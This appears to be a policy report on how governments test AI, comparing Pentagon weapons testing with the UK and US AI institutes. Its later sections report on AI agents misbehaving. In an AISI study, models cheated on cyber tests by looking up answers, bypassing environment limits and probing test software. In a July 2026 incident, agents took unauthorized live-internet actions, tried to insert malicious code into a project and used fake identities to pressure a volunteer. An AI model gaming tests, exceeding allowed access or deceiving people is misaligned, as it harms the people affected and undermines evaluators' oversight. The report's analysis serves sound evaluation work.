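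Some faults appear only when a system has to work with other systems. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar data from many ships and aircraft into one picture. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* reports that in Navy tests on a new radar plane, the E-2D Hawkeye, the capability produced many more duplicate tracks than the existing system and did not work properly with the plane's mission computer. It also followed aircraft less consistently than the version on the older E-2C. The Navy put off full production until it could find and fix the causes, and planned another operational test to check the repairs.

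How testers analyze the results can matter as much as the test. Another Navy system helps helicopters aim missiles at small, fast boats. It seemed to meet its requirements when testers averaged all the results, but a closer analysis found that it was failing badly in certain conditions. Suppose a system hits 90% of targets in 80 easy trials and 50% in 20 hard ones. It would average 82%, enough to pass a requirement of 80%. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low average may instead hide one dangerous task that the model does well.

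### What the law lets DOT&E do

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favor. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the reasons included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The director can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, see any department records needed for the job, and send observers to any operational test.

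Operational testing of a major program cannot begin until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many copies of the system the program must buy for testing. After testing, the director reports whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Under the U.S. Code, the director must send the same report to the Secretary and to Congress, and the Secretary may only add comments. The Pentagon can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until Congress has received the report.

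However, DOT&E cannot veto a weapon. The law requires a report, but the department may go ahead even if the report is damning. The office has influence because the congressional committees that fund the program see officials make that decision.

### Why weapon programs run late

Program managers have reasons to resent independent testing. The law makes each program pay for its own operational tests, and a bad result can delay production. The Army, Navy and Air Force also have their own operational test agencies, so DOT&E can look like a second layer of supervision. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that programs and DOT&E have different incentives, which can cause tension. But officials from the military services identified few serious disputes and told GAO that the two sides usually settled their differences with modest changes.

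DOT&E has tried to measure how much testing delays programs. For its 2014 annual report, it studied 115 programs that had been delayed by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. The delays lasted up to 15 years, and most had more than one cause.

| Reason that contributed to the delay | Programs | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 | 76% |
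| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 | 53% |
| Cost growth large enough to trigger a legal review | 34 | 30% |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 | 23% |

Problems with the tests themselves were the least common reason for delay and never the only one. Of the 87 programs with performance problems, 38 had them only in developmental testing, 32 in both developmental and operational testing, and 17 only in operational testing. Those 17 are the best evidence here for a separate operational test, because in each case developmental testing had not revealed a problem that delayed the program.

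The Patriot PAC-3 missile seems to have followed this pattern. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update of the study, records a delay of at least 17 years to full production. It lists management issues and problems found in operational testing as causes, but not problems found in developmental testing. Developmental testing may still have found problems that the analysts didn't consider a reason for the delay.

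DOT&E was judging its own value, so it had an interest in the answer. An earlier study has somewhat more independent backing. Military Periscope (2011) reports that an independent team reviewed 40 programs and found testing-related delays in only seven. The Pentagon's top acquisition official, who had less reason to defend the testers, signed the memo on the results with DOT&E's director.

The 2014 study also included only programs that ran late, so it cannot show how often testing delays programs in general, or how many programs stayed on schedule because nobody tested them hard enough. DOT&E overstates one result when it reports that performance problems found in testing significantly affect the length of a delay. Its own statistics give this only weak support. The p-value, which is smaller when the evidence is stronger, was 0.11 for problems found in operational testing and over 0.30 for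 those found in developmental testing. Manufacturing, software and integration problems had a much clearer link to long delays, with a p-value of 0.001.

The ground control system for GPS satellites, known as OCX, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a delay comes from testing or from the faults that testing reveals. A GAO official told Federal News Network that the program had slipped by another 14 months, partly because it struggled to meet the performance requirements set for testing. The Space Force ended the program in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, which suggests that the system had serious problems of its own, even if a manager might have blamed the requirements.

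### Buying before the tests are done

Testing is less useful to a buyer that has already committed to a purchase. The Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing the T-7, a jet for training pilots. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), GAO expects most of the plane's developmental testing to finish two years later, in April 2028, and the rest in May 2029. If the later tests find a fault, the Air Force may have to modify planes it has already bought. GAO attributes the long delay in testing partly to a shortage of test aircraft, caused by maintenance staffing problems and missing spare parts.

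GAO has the same concern about the HACM, a hypersonic missile that the Air Force plans to start producing before flight tests have demonstrated everything it is supposed to do. In a passage quoted by DefenseScoop, GAO warns that starting production this early raises the risk of expensive rework. The Army has already had this problem with a headset for soldiers. According to a summary by Legis1 of GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Army is putting nearly 10,000 headsets into storage because they don't meet soldiers' needs.

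AI developers can sometimes correct a mistake more cheaply than defense programs can. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability after release, the developer can change a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall published weights, so evaluations of models with published weights are more useful before release.

Testing only at the end of development also causes problems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policies with those of leading companies, which test complex products repeatedly as they develop them. The companies also involved testers early, but Pentagon policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely left this out. GAO made 13 recommendations and reported that the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

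An AI institute could apply this lesson by talking to developers while they are still training a model, so that it can prepare tests before it gets access. A supplier can do the same only if it is on a longer contract, rather than hired after the model arrives, and the developer is willing to share its plans.

### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order left the office with 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended all contractor support within seven days, and put the office's senior leaders on leave. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The new acting director had been the Navy's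 deputy for test and evaluation, so he now oversaw the testing of programs run by his former service.

The cuts may have had another motive. DOT&E had planned to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense project, and unnamed sources told Defense News that this had at least partly triggered the cuts (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*).

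Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, while Senator Warren's office puts the number of authorized civilian positions at 126. The positions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89:

| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
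|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained some positions but still had about half as many as it started with. The number of programs it oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. By these figures, the workload rose from about three programs per civilian position to nearly six right after the cuts, then fell to just under four. Several factors contributed to the drop in programs, so the cuts may not account for all of it.

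The office lost expertise, which the average doesn't show. Its action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. An AI institute would have a similar problem if it lost its only virologist, even if it still employed many cybersecurity experts.

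DOT&E also oversees few of the weapons programs in the Pentagon's fast-track buying process. In fiscal year 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand this oversight. But by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Action officers worry that the military services could choose the fast track to avoid some tests. A voluntary AI regime has a bigger gap, since a developer can avoid testing by not taking part.

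GAO's evidence is about the risk of missed faults, and it comes largely from people who took on the work of colleagues they lost in the cuts. GAO does not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts, though about a year is probably too short for such a case to come to light. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganization.

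Congress responded in the defense act of December 2025. The amended law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job and to fund contracts with outside research centers, but the Secretary still decides how much is enough.

Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E had since removed all public reports from its website. The law requires DOT&E to send Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, but the section setting out this duty doesn't mention a website. DOT&E kept its legal powers but lost most of its civilian posts within weeks. An AI institute with strong legal powers could be just as vulnerable if its minister controlled its budget.

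### Research centers on long contracts

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit, has long supplied DOT&E with analysts through a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a private organization that works for a government sponsor over many years. Several of the organizations that ran TrojAI's tests have a similar status. Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute are FFRDCs, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a university-affiliated research center (UARC).

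A sponsor typically signs an agreement with a federally funded center for up to five years, then reviews whether it still needs the center before renewing. The sponsor can assign new tasks without holding a competition for each one. In return, the center accepts limits on its other business and generally may not compete with private firms for government contracts. Companies can therefore more easily trust the center with data they would hide from a rival. University-affiliated centers also have long-term contracts for their core work but usually have more freedom to compete for other work.

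A nonprofit center that isn't paid per test item has little reason to neglect quality that is hard to measure, and its analysts can spend years on the same problem. The amended law lists the help that DOT&E may buy from these centers, including test planning, data analysis and drafting reports. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, notes that contractors have historically filled gaps in the expertise of DOT&E's staff.

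Critics object to the cost and the lack of competitive bidding, and private contractors complain that the centers take work contractors could do. Congress has limited how many staff-years the defense centers may charge for. Independence is also at risk, because a center that avoids commercial clients depends heavily on its sponsor and may hesitate to give it unwelcome news. IDA prepared a briefing on program delays that DOT&E used to defend its own testing. The findings may well be right, but they would have been more convincing from an analyst with a different sponsor.

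IDA also managed the Pentagon's raw test data, so when its contract stopped after the 2025 order, DOT&E's staff had trouble getting the data for about two months. GAO raises the possibility of the department running its own repository. An AI institute could avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of every test, log and result from the first day of a contract.

The rules on conflicts of interest would be harder to copy. DOT&E may not hire advisers to help test a system if they have helped develop, produce or test it for a military service or another defense contractor. The director can waive the rule by explaining in writing how the advisers will stay impartial, and the department's inspector general reviews each waiver. A strict version for AI would exclude any supplier that had tested the same model for its developer. Since so few organizations can test for biological risks, an institute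 might need waivers often, or it could offer one supplier enough steady work that the supplier could give up its developer clients.

### Testing AI in the Pentagon

The Pentagon has had to adapt its testing methods to its own AI systems. A 2023 National Academies study of AI testing in the Air Force found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended putting a senior official in charge of promoting one. It also favored continuous testing, because an AI system may change after the Air Force starts using it, which makes separate developmental and operational stages a poor fit.

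The Pentagon has since issued some guidance, in a December 2024 manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Less than six months later, the order cutting DOT&E removed about two thirds of the civilian positions in the office, which oversees this testing. The Pentagon's AI office had meanwhile set up the testing agreement with 79 vendors and run the bias bounties described earlier. These were ways to find testers and faults, but they didn't give the department a common standard for deciding whether an AI system was good enough.

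Congress called for a department-wide AI framework in the same defense act that strengthened DOT&E's claim to funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1533 requires the Secretary to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models and write the framework, which will include performance standards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework yet.

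In November 2026 the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). There is no public sign that the new name has changed how the Pentagon tests AI.

### Where the comparison with AI institutes breaks down

The Pentagon buys the systems it tests. If a weapon fails, the department can delay the production order, demand repairs or cancel the program, and the contractor may lose billions of dollars. An AI institute usually tests a product that belongs to the developer, who can sell it to other customers whatever the results. The EU AI Office is the exception because it can fine developers and restrict models. The defense approach therefore fits best when a government is buying an AI system for its own use, because it can make payment depend on the results.

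Control over the product also affects how thorough a test can be. DOT&E decides how many missiles or vehicles a program must supply for testing, and a delay gives testers more time with them. CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The American classified process allows at most 30 days, while the shortest delay in DOT&E's study was six months. A developer might replace a model before an AI institute could finish a full sequence of developmental and operational tests.

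Defense contractors and AI developers also want different test results. A defense contractor wants its weapon to perform well, so it has a strong reason to help testers get the best out of it. An AI developer may prefer its model to score low on a test of hacking or virology, because a high score could delay the release or require expensive safeguards. The institute therefore has to supply its own motivation for strong elicitation, and a contract for that work cannot simply copy one for weapons testing.

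Finally, operational tests use typical soldiers because typical soldiers will use the weapon. A laboratory trial that gives AI to novices follows the same logic, but a model's most dangerous user may be an unusually skilled attacker, whom a sample of typical users would miss. The rule against contractor staff taking part in operational tests makes sense for weapons, since soldiers in combat will have only the contractor support that the military planned for. An AI evaluator that followed the same rule might exclude the engineers who know best how to bring out the model's full ability. An institute could use their advice on tools and prompts but still choose the tests, score them and make the final judgment itself.

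## Standing evaluation teams inside government

A government with its own evaluators can test a model without buying anything first. It has already hired the staff, paid for the computing and agreed terms with developers, so it can use most of a 30-day access period for testing. But it also pays for the team when there is no new model to test. Britain spends about eight times as much on such a team as the United States does.

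### What the team has ready

The staff matter most. A team needs engineers to run tests, specialists in fields such as hacking and virology, and people who can interpret long records of a model's work. It also needs enough computing power to start a large test without requesting more funding.

Secure rooms and networks protect secret test questions and unreleased models. They also let staff with security clearances use intelligence about real attackers. AISI argued in a 2024 post that state evaluators are uniquely able to use such information in their tests. This is plausible, since a supplier without clearance can't test for an attack method it isn't allowed to know about.

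Testing in-house also means that fewer organizations handle the model. The British defense think tank RUSI studied the security of outside evaluators' access to AI models with support from Google, which RUSI (2026) discloses. Louise Marie Hurel, one of the researchers, called the risks "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. These risks include theft of the developer's secrets and attacks by state-backed hackers. Testing in a government laboratory reduces the number of targets from several to one, although that laboratory is still attractive to attackers.

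A team that keeps its old tests can also compare new models with earlier ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2025 that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Separate suppliers with their own tests would have struggled to measure that change. But the team must constantly add new tests. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built.

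Finally, the team knows whom to call at each developer when access fails or a safeguard that should be off for testing is still on. With this preparation, it could connect to a model on the first day, run its existing tests in the first week, and spend the next two weeks improving elicitation wherever the results look suspiciously low. But even a standing team could not finish a new laboratory trial in three weeks.

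### When to make and when to buy

The economist Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize for this research, compared the cost of buying work from a supplier with the cost of organizing it in-house. His theory, transaction-cost economics, favors the in-house option when an organization needs the work often, can't predict what it will involve, and would otherwise depend on a supplier with knowledge or equipment specific to that one buyer.

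Many firms may compete for a government's first evaluation contract, but the winner gains bargaining power as it learns the government's systems, gets security clearance for its staff and builds tools to fit. Suppose a replacement would need three months and £200,000 to catch up. The current supplier can raise its price by almost £200,000 before switching would save the government money, and by more if a model must be tested next week, because no other firm could be ready in time. A government that employs its own evaluators avoids most of this problem, though a few irreplaceable experts could still threaten to leave.

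Frontier evaluations fit the theory well. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) states that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, which is about one a month since November 2023. Each new model changes the work, and knowledge of one institute's secret tests is of little use to other clients.

A permanent team is worth its fixed cost only if the government needs evaluations often enough. In a hypothetical case, a team costs £2.5 million a year plus £50,000 of computing for each evaluation, while a supplier charges £250,000 per evaluation and each purchase takes up £50,000 of officials' time. The two options cost the same at ten evaluations a year, when the £250,000 the team saves on each one adds up to its £2.5 million fixed cost. At 12 a year, the team is cheaper (£3.1 million against £3.6 million), but at five, buying is cheaper (£1.5 million against £2.75 million).

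This comparison leaves out the value of getting results before the release decision, an advantage for the team. It also leaves out the savings a supplier can make by serving several clients. SecureBio can apply what it learns about biological tests to its work for both the American center and the EU AI Office, and a university laboratory can do other research between uplift trials. A government that needs only one uplift trial a year would waste money by building its own laboratory.

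A long contract can provide some of the benefits of employment. UK AISI's broad £5 million agreement with Rethink Priorities UK gives the supplier time to learn how the institute works, and federally funded research centers learn how the Pentagon works over many years. Transaction costs are therefore a stronger argument against making a new purchase for each model than against using outside suppliers in general.

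### Knowing enough to buy well

A government that buys most of its evaluations still needs some evaluators of its own to write the threat model, recognize the stronger bid, plant flaws for suppliers to find, and notice when a report relies on weak elicitation.

The best evidence that the buyer's competence matters comes from ordinary federal contracts. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied US government purchases of services and construction works. It measured each bureau's competence with a survey of federal employees and compared it with the delays, cost overruns and renegotiations on the bureau's contracts. Because difficult contracts might make a good bureau look bad, the study used the deaths of certain types of employees, which reduce a bureau's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts.

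Greater competence reduced all three problems. Decarolis and colleagues estimated that if every bureau were as competent as NASA, which was in about the top tenth, cost overruns in their sample would fall by $6.7 billion and delays by a total of 4.8 million days. Cooperation within the office seemed to be an important reason for the better results, which suggests that hiring one expert to advise an inexperienced purchasing team may not achieve much.

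The study measured whether contracts finished on time and within budget, and a poor AI evaluation can do both. But competence probably matters more for evaluations, because weak elicitation is harder to notice than a late building.

UK AISI worked with suppliers from the start. In early 2024 it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organizations, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, was an early supplier. In 2026 AISI and Irregular published evidence that evaluators need to let recent models use large amounts of text and computing to see what the models can do in cyber tasks (AISI). Such joint work improves elicitation in ways that would be hard to specify as a deliverable.

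### UK AISI's people and money

DSIT employed one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, arrived in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 (AISI (2024)) and over 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

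DSIT's research budget includes £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. That is up to about £600,000 for each technical employee, far more than anyone's salary, so much of it must go on computing, other staff, grants and suppliers. UK AISI does not appear to publish how it splits its spending between its own work and outside work. It awarded the evaluation fund, the Rethink Priorities contract and the eight earlier contracts described above over about a year and a half. Together they were worth about £10.6 million, less than a fifth of one year's budget at the new rate. This suggests that the institute does most of its evaluation work itself, although the total excludes cloud computing and any secret contracts.

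The institute pays less than AI companies do. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000, about half of it a technical allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. Departments usually have to recruit through open competition, which can be slow, but the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment, can allow exceptions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay, and cites the Commission's account of its support for urgent and specialist hiring. Britain could offer the same technical allowance elsewhere in government, but other departments might reasonably ask why their own scarce specialists earn less.

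In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free program that gives models tools, runs tests and grades the answers. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, along with tools for isolating AI agents and analyzing what they did. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes use Inspect, including the American institute. Sharing software makes results easier to reproduce, but a fault in it could affect several governments' results at once.

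### A test of whether models cheat

UK AISI publishes evaluations regularly. In April 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. In July it assessed China's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute's testing had found many vulnerabilities in AI models. Such counts show that the staff find real problems, but they don't measure how many the staff miss.

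Its study of cheating, also from July, shows why permanent staff are useful. The institute defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. In its cyber tests, models search for a hidden piece of text within set limits. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the results for five models, each of which did 475 runs:

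| Model | Runs with cheating | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

Models looked up answers on the web, bypassed the limits of their test environment and probed the software that ran the test. When evaluators asked about this behavior afterward, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the differences between neighboring models in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

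Undetected cheating can badly distort a score. Suppose a model appears to succeed in 240 of 475 runs, or 51%, but cheated in 60 of the successful ones. Counting those 60 runs as failures lowers the success rate to 38%, while excluding them lowers it to 43%. Each figure could be the right one for some purpose, even the 51%, since a real attacker would be happy to use a shortcut. An evaluator therefore has to read what the model did and decide which figure the government needs. A contractor paid for each completed run has little reason to do this.

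### The incident in July 2026

One week after publishing the study, UK AISI discovered that AI agents in another of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

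Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are specific to an unusual test, in which the evaluators gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most that the models could do.

Both choices are normal ways to strengthen elicitation, but the institute also made mistakes. Some instructions wrongly led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. This made the test more dangerous and also less valid, because an agent's failure at a task that seems impossible is weak evidence about its ability. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people. The institute also had no system to monitor the test in real time. The unauthorized actions began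 on 25 July, but its general security monitoring did not flag them until 28 July. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

In March the institute published a test of whether agents can break out of their isolated environments, and in April it examined what an agent inside one could learn about its surroundings. Three weeks before the incident it described using AI to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. In the incident, however, the agents misused internet access that the evaluators had given them, rather than breaking out. The institute admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider it as models improved, so even an experienced team can become used to a method that was safe the year before.

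UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, long enough to miss two consecutive 30-day access periods. On 1 October it announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work and could resume most of its testing (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). With help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with its own specialists, it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. A government with only one team that can run a particular test should expect such pauses and arrange a substitute in advance.

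Hiring private evaluators would not have removed the danger. OpenAI says that on 29 July, the day after the British discovery, Irregular reported an incident with OpenAI models in its own cyber tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents that month, attributed them to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator, and stopped external cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks (Reuters). Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three further events in October, when agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

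Unlike a supplier, a government team has no customer who can refuse to accept its work. UK AISI itself found the problem, investigated it and decided when to resume. It planned an independent review by METR, which is a sensible way to fill the gap. Ideally, an institute would arrange such reviews before anything goes wrong and let the reviewer choose which tests to inspect.

The standing team also turned quickly to the new danger. By 28 September, two months after the discovery, UK AISI had published an evaluation of whether models carry out unauthorized attacks on software projects in simulations. In the evaluation, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supplier on a fixed-scope contract would probably have had to amend it before starting this work.

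### CAISSI's smaller and less stable team

The American center, CAISI, has had a much harder time. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November carried by ABC News. That implies about $80 million for UK AISI, which agrees with DSIT's figures at $1.33 to the pound.

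| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About £60 million on average from 2026–27 | $10 million |
| Length of the funding plan | Four years | The US government normally sets budgets one year at a time |
| Leadership | A director, who joined in 2025 | An acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Reported output | More than 30 models tested by spring 2026 | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 |

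The two institutes' outputs aren't comparable, because one counted models and the other counted evaluations, which vary in size. CAISI can also draw on other agencies' staff through the TRAINS Taskforce. But its budget limits how much evaluation work it can do itself or buy. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, 40 employees would use the whole budget and leave nothing for computing. A single contract the size of UK AISI's £950,000 purchase of chemistry and biology tests would take about an eighth of the budget.

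Leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. A department official said everyone had understood that Fall's appointment was interim, and Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director in November. It had also lost other staff and stopped publishing its research.

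Britain's institute also changed its leader. Adam Beaumont had been director for only a few months when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). But one change is much less disruptive than several in a year, particularly if the budget and senior researchers stay in place.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry, while others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because an official who answers to the White House may get faster decisions but also has more to lose from an unwelcome result.

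There is little sign so far of much new money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers. Its summary supports research on AI and other strategic fields at NIST and two other agencies, but gives no figure for CAISSI. The center's current $10 million would be about 0.01% of the total, so even a large increase would barely change it.

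### What a permanent team costs

The fixed cost is easiest to justify if the team has useful work between model releases. UK AISI's staff write new tests, improve their software and study how to test better. In 2026, for example, they showed that raising the usual limits on computing changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. But there is always more research to do, and it can crowd out testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. The institute already funds some research through its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from the institute and its partners and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026.

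A permanent team also has a fixed size, but its workload varies because developers choose their own release dates. If the team can test two models at a time and four arrive in the same month, it must delay two or test all four less thoroughly. Hiring enough people for the busiest month would leave many without urgent work in other months. Getting extra staff through an agreement with an outside supplier would cost less, if the supplier already knows the institute's tests.

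Low pay is a more serious problem. UK AISI has so far recruited well despite it, partly because it offers interesting work on unreleased models. The White House interrupted its access to those models for 17 days in autumn 2026, and a longer interruption could also make recruitment harder.

Staff may also leave for the developers they test. UK AISI does not appear to publish how long its people stay, but short stays would reduce its capacity. For example, if 100 employees stay for an average of two years, the institute must replace 50 of them each year. If each replacement loses three months of work to learning the job, the institute loses 12.5 person-years annually, or an eighth of its capacity. With an average stay of four years, it would lose half as much. Good records help, but much of the skill of elicitation is hard to write down.

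Departures can also threaten independence, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. A ban on joining developers for a year or two would reduce this risk, but it would also discourage recruits who already earn less than they could elsewhere. Hiring people from developers is useful because they know how to get the most out of the developers' models. UK AISI's early leaders included a recruit from Google DeepMind. A more practical policy than a ban would keep staff off evaluations of a former employer for a time, and require anyone discussing a job with a developer to say so and stop testing its models.

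Members of a single team also tend to share assumptions, as the July incident showed. Outsiders regularly find weaknesses that official testers have not reported. The Star mentions researchers in Italy who got bomb-related instructions from a model by writing to it in verse. Bounties and independent retests can add some of the variety that a single team lacks.

Politics may be the largest risk, because it can affect the whole team at once. The Trump administration dropped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome, then returned to voluntary testing after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability (Cybersecurity Dive). A government that closes its team when concern is low can't rebuild it in a few weeks when concern returns. Even with strong support from ministers, UK AISI took almost a year to grow from one researcher in its department to just over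 30.

Funding for several years gives some protection, since staff can accept a job without worrying about the next budget. But a later government can still cut the team, as Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office. Suppliers with other clients can preserve some expertise through such cuts, which is another reason for a government with a strong team of its own to keep buying some evaluations from outside.

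## Independence, access and the right to publish

Under any of these arrangements, a developer or a government can weaken an evaluation by influencing the evaluator, restricting what the evaluator sees or keeping the findings private. The best evidence on how such conditions affect an evaluator's honesty comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

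### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside auditor. The plant chose and paid the auditor, which gave auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

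Under the state's existing rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new terms and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

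- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

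Under the old terms, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% did according to the colleges' measurements. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of terms and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the terms and not from hiring more honest firms.

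About six months after the last audits, plants under the new terms also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

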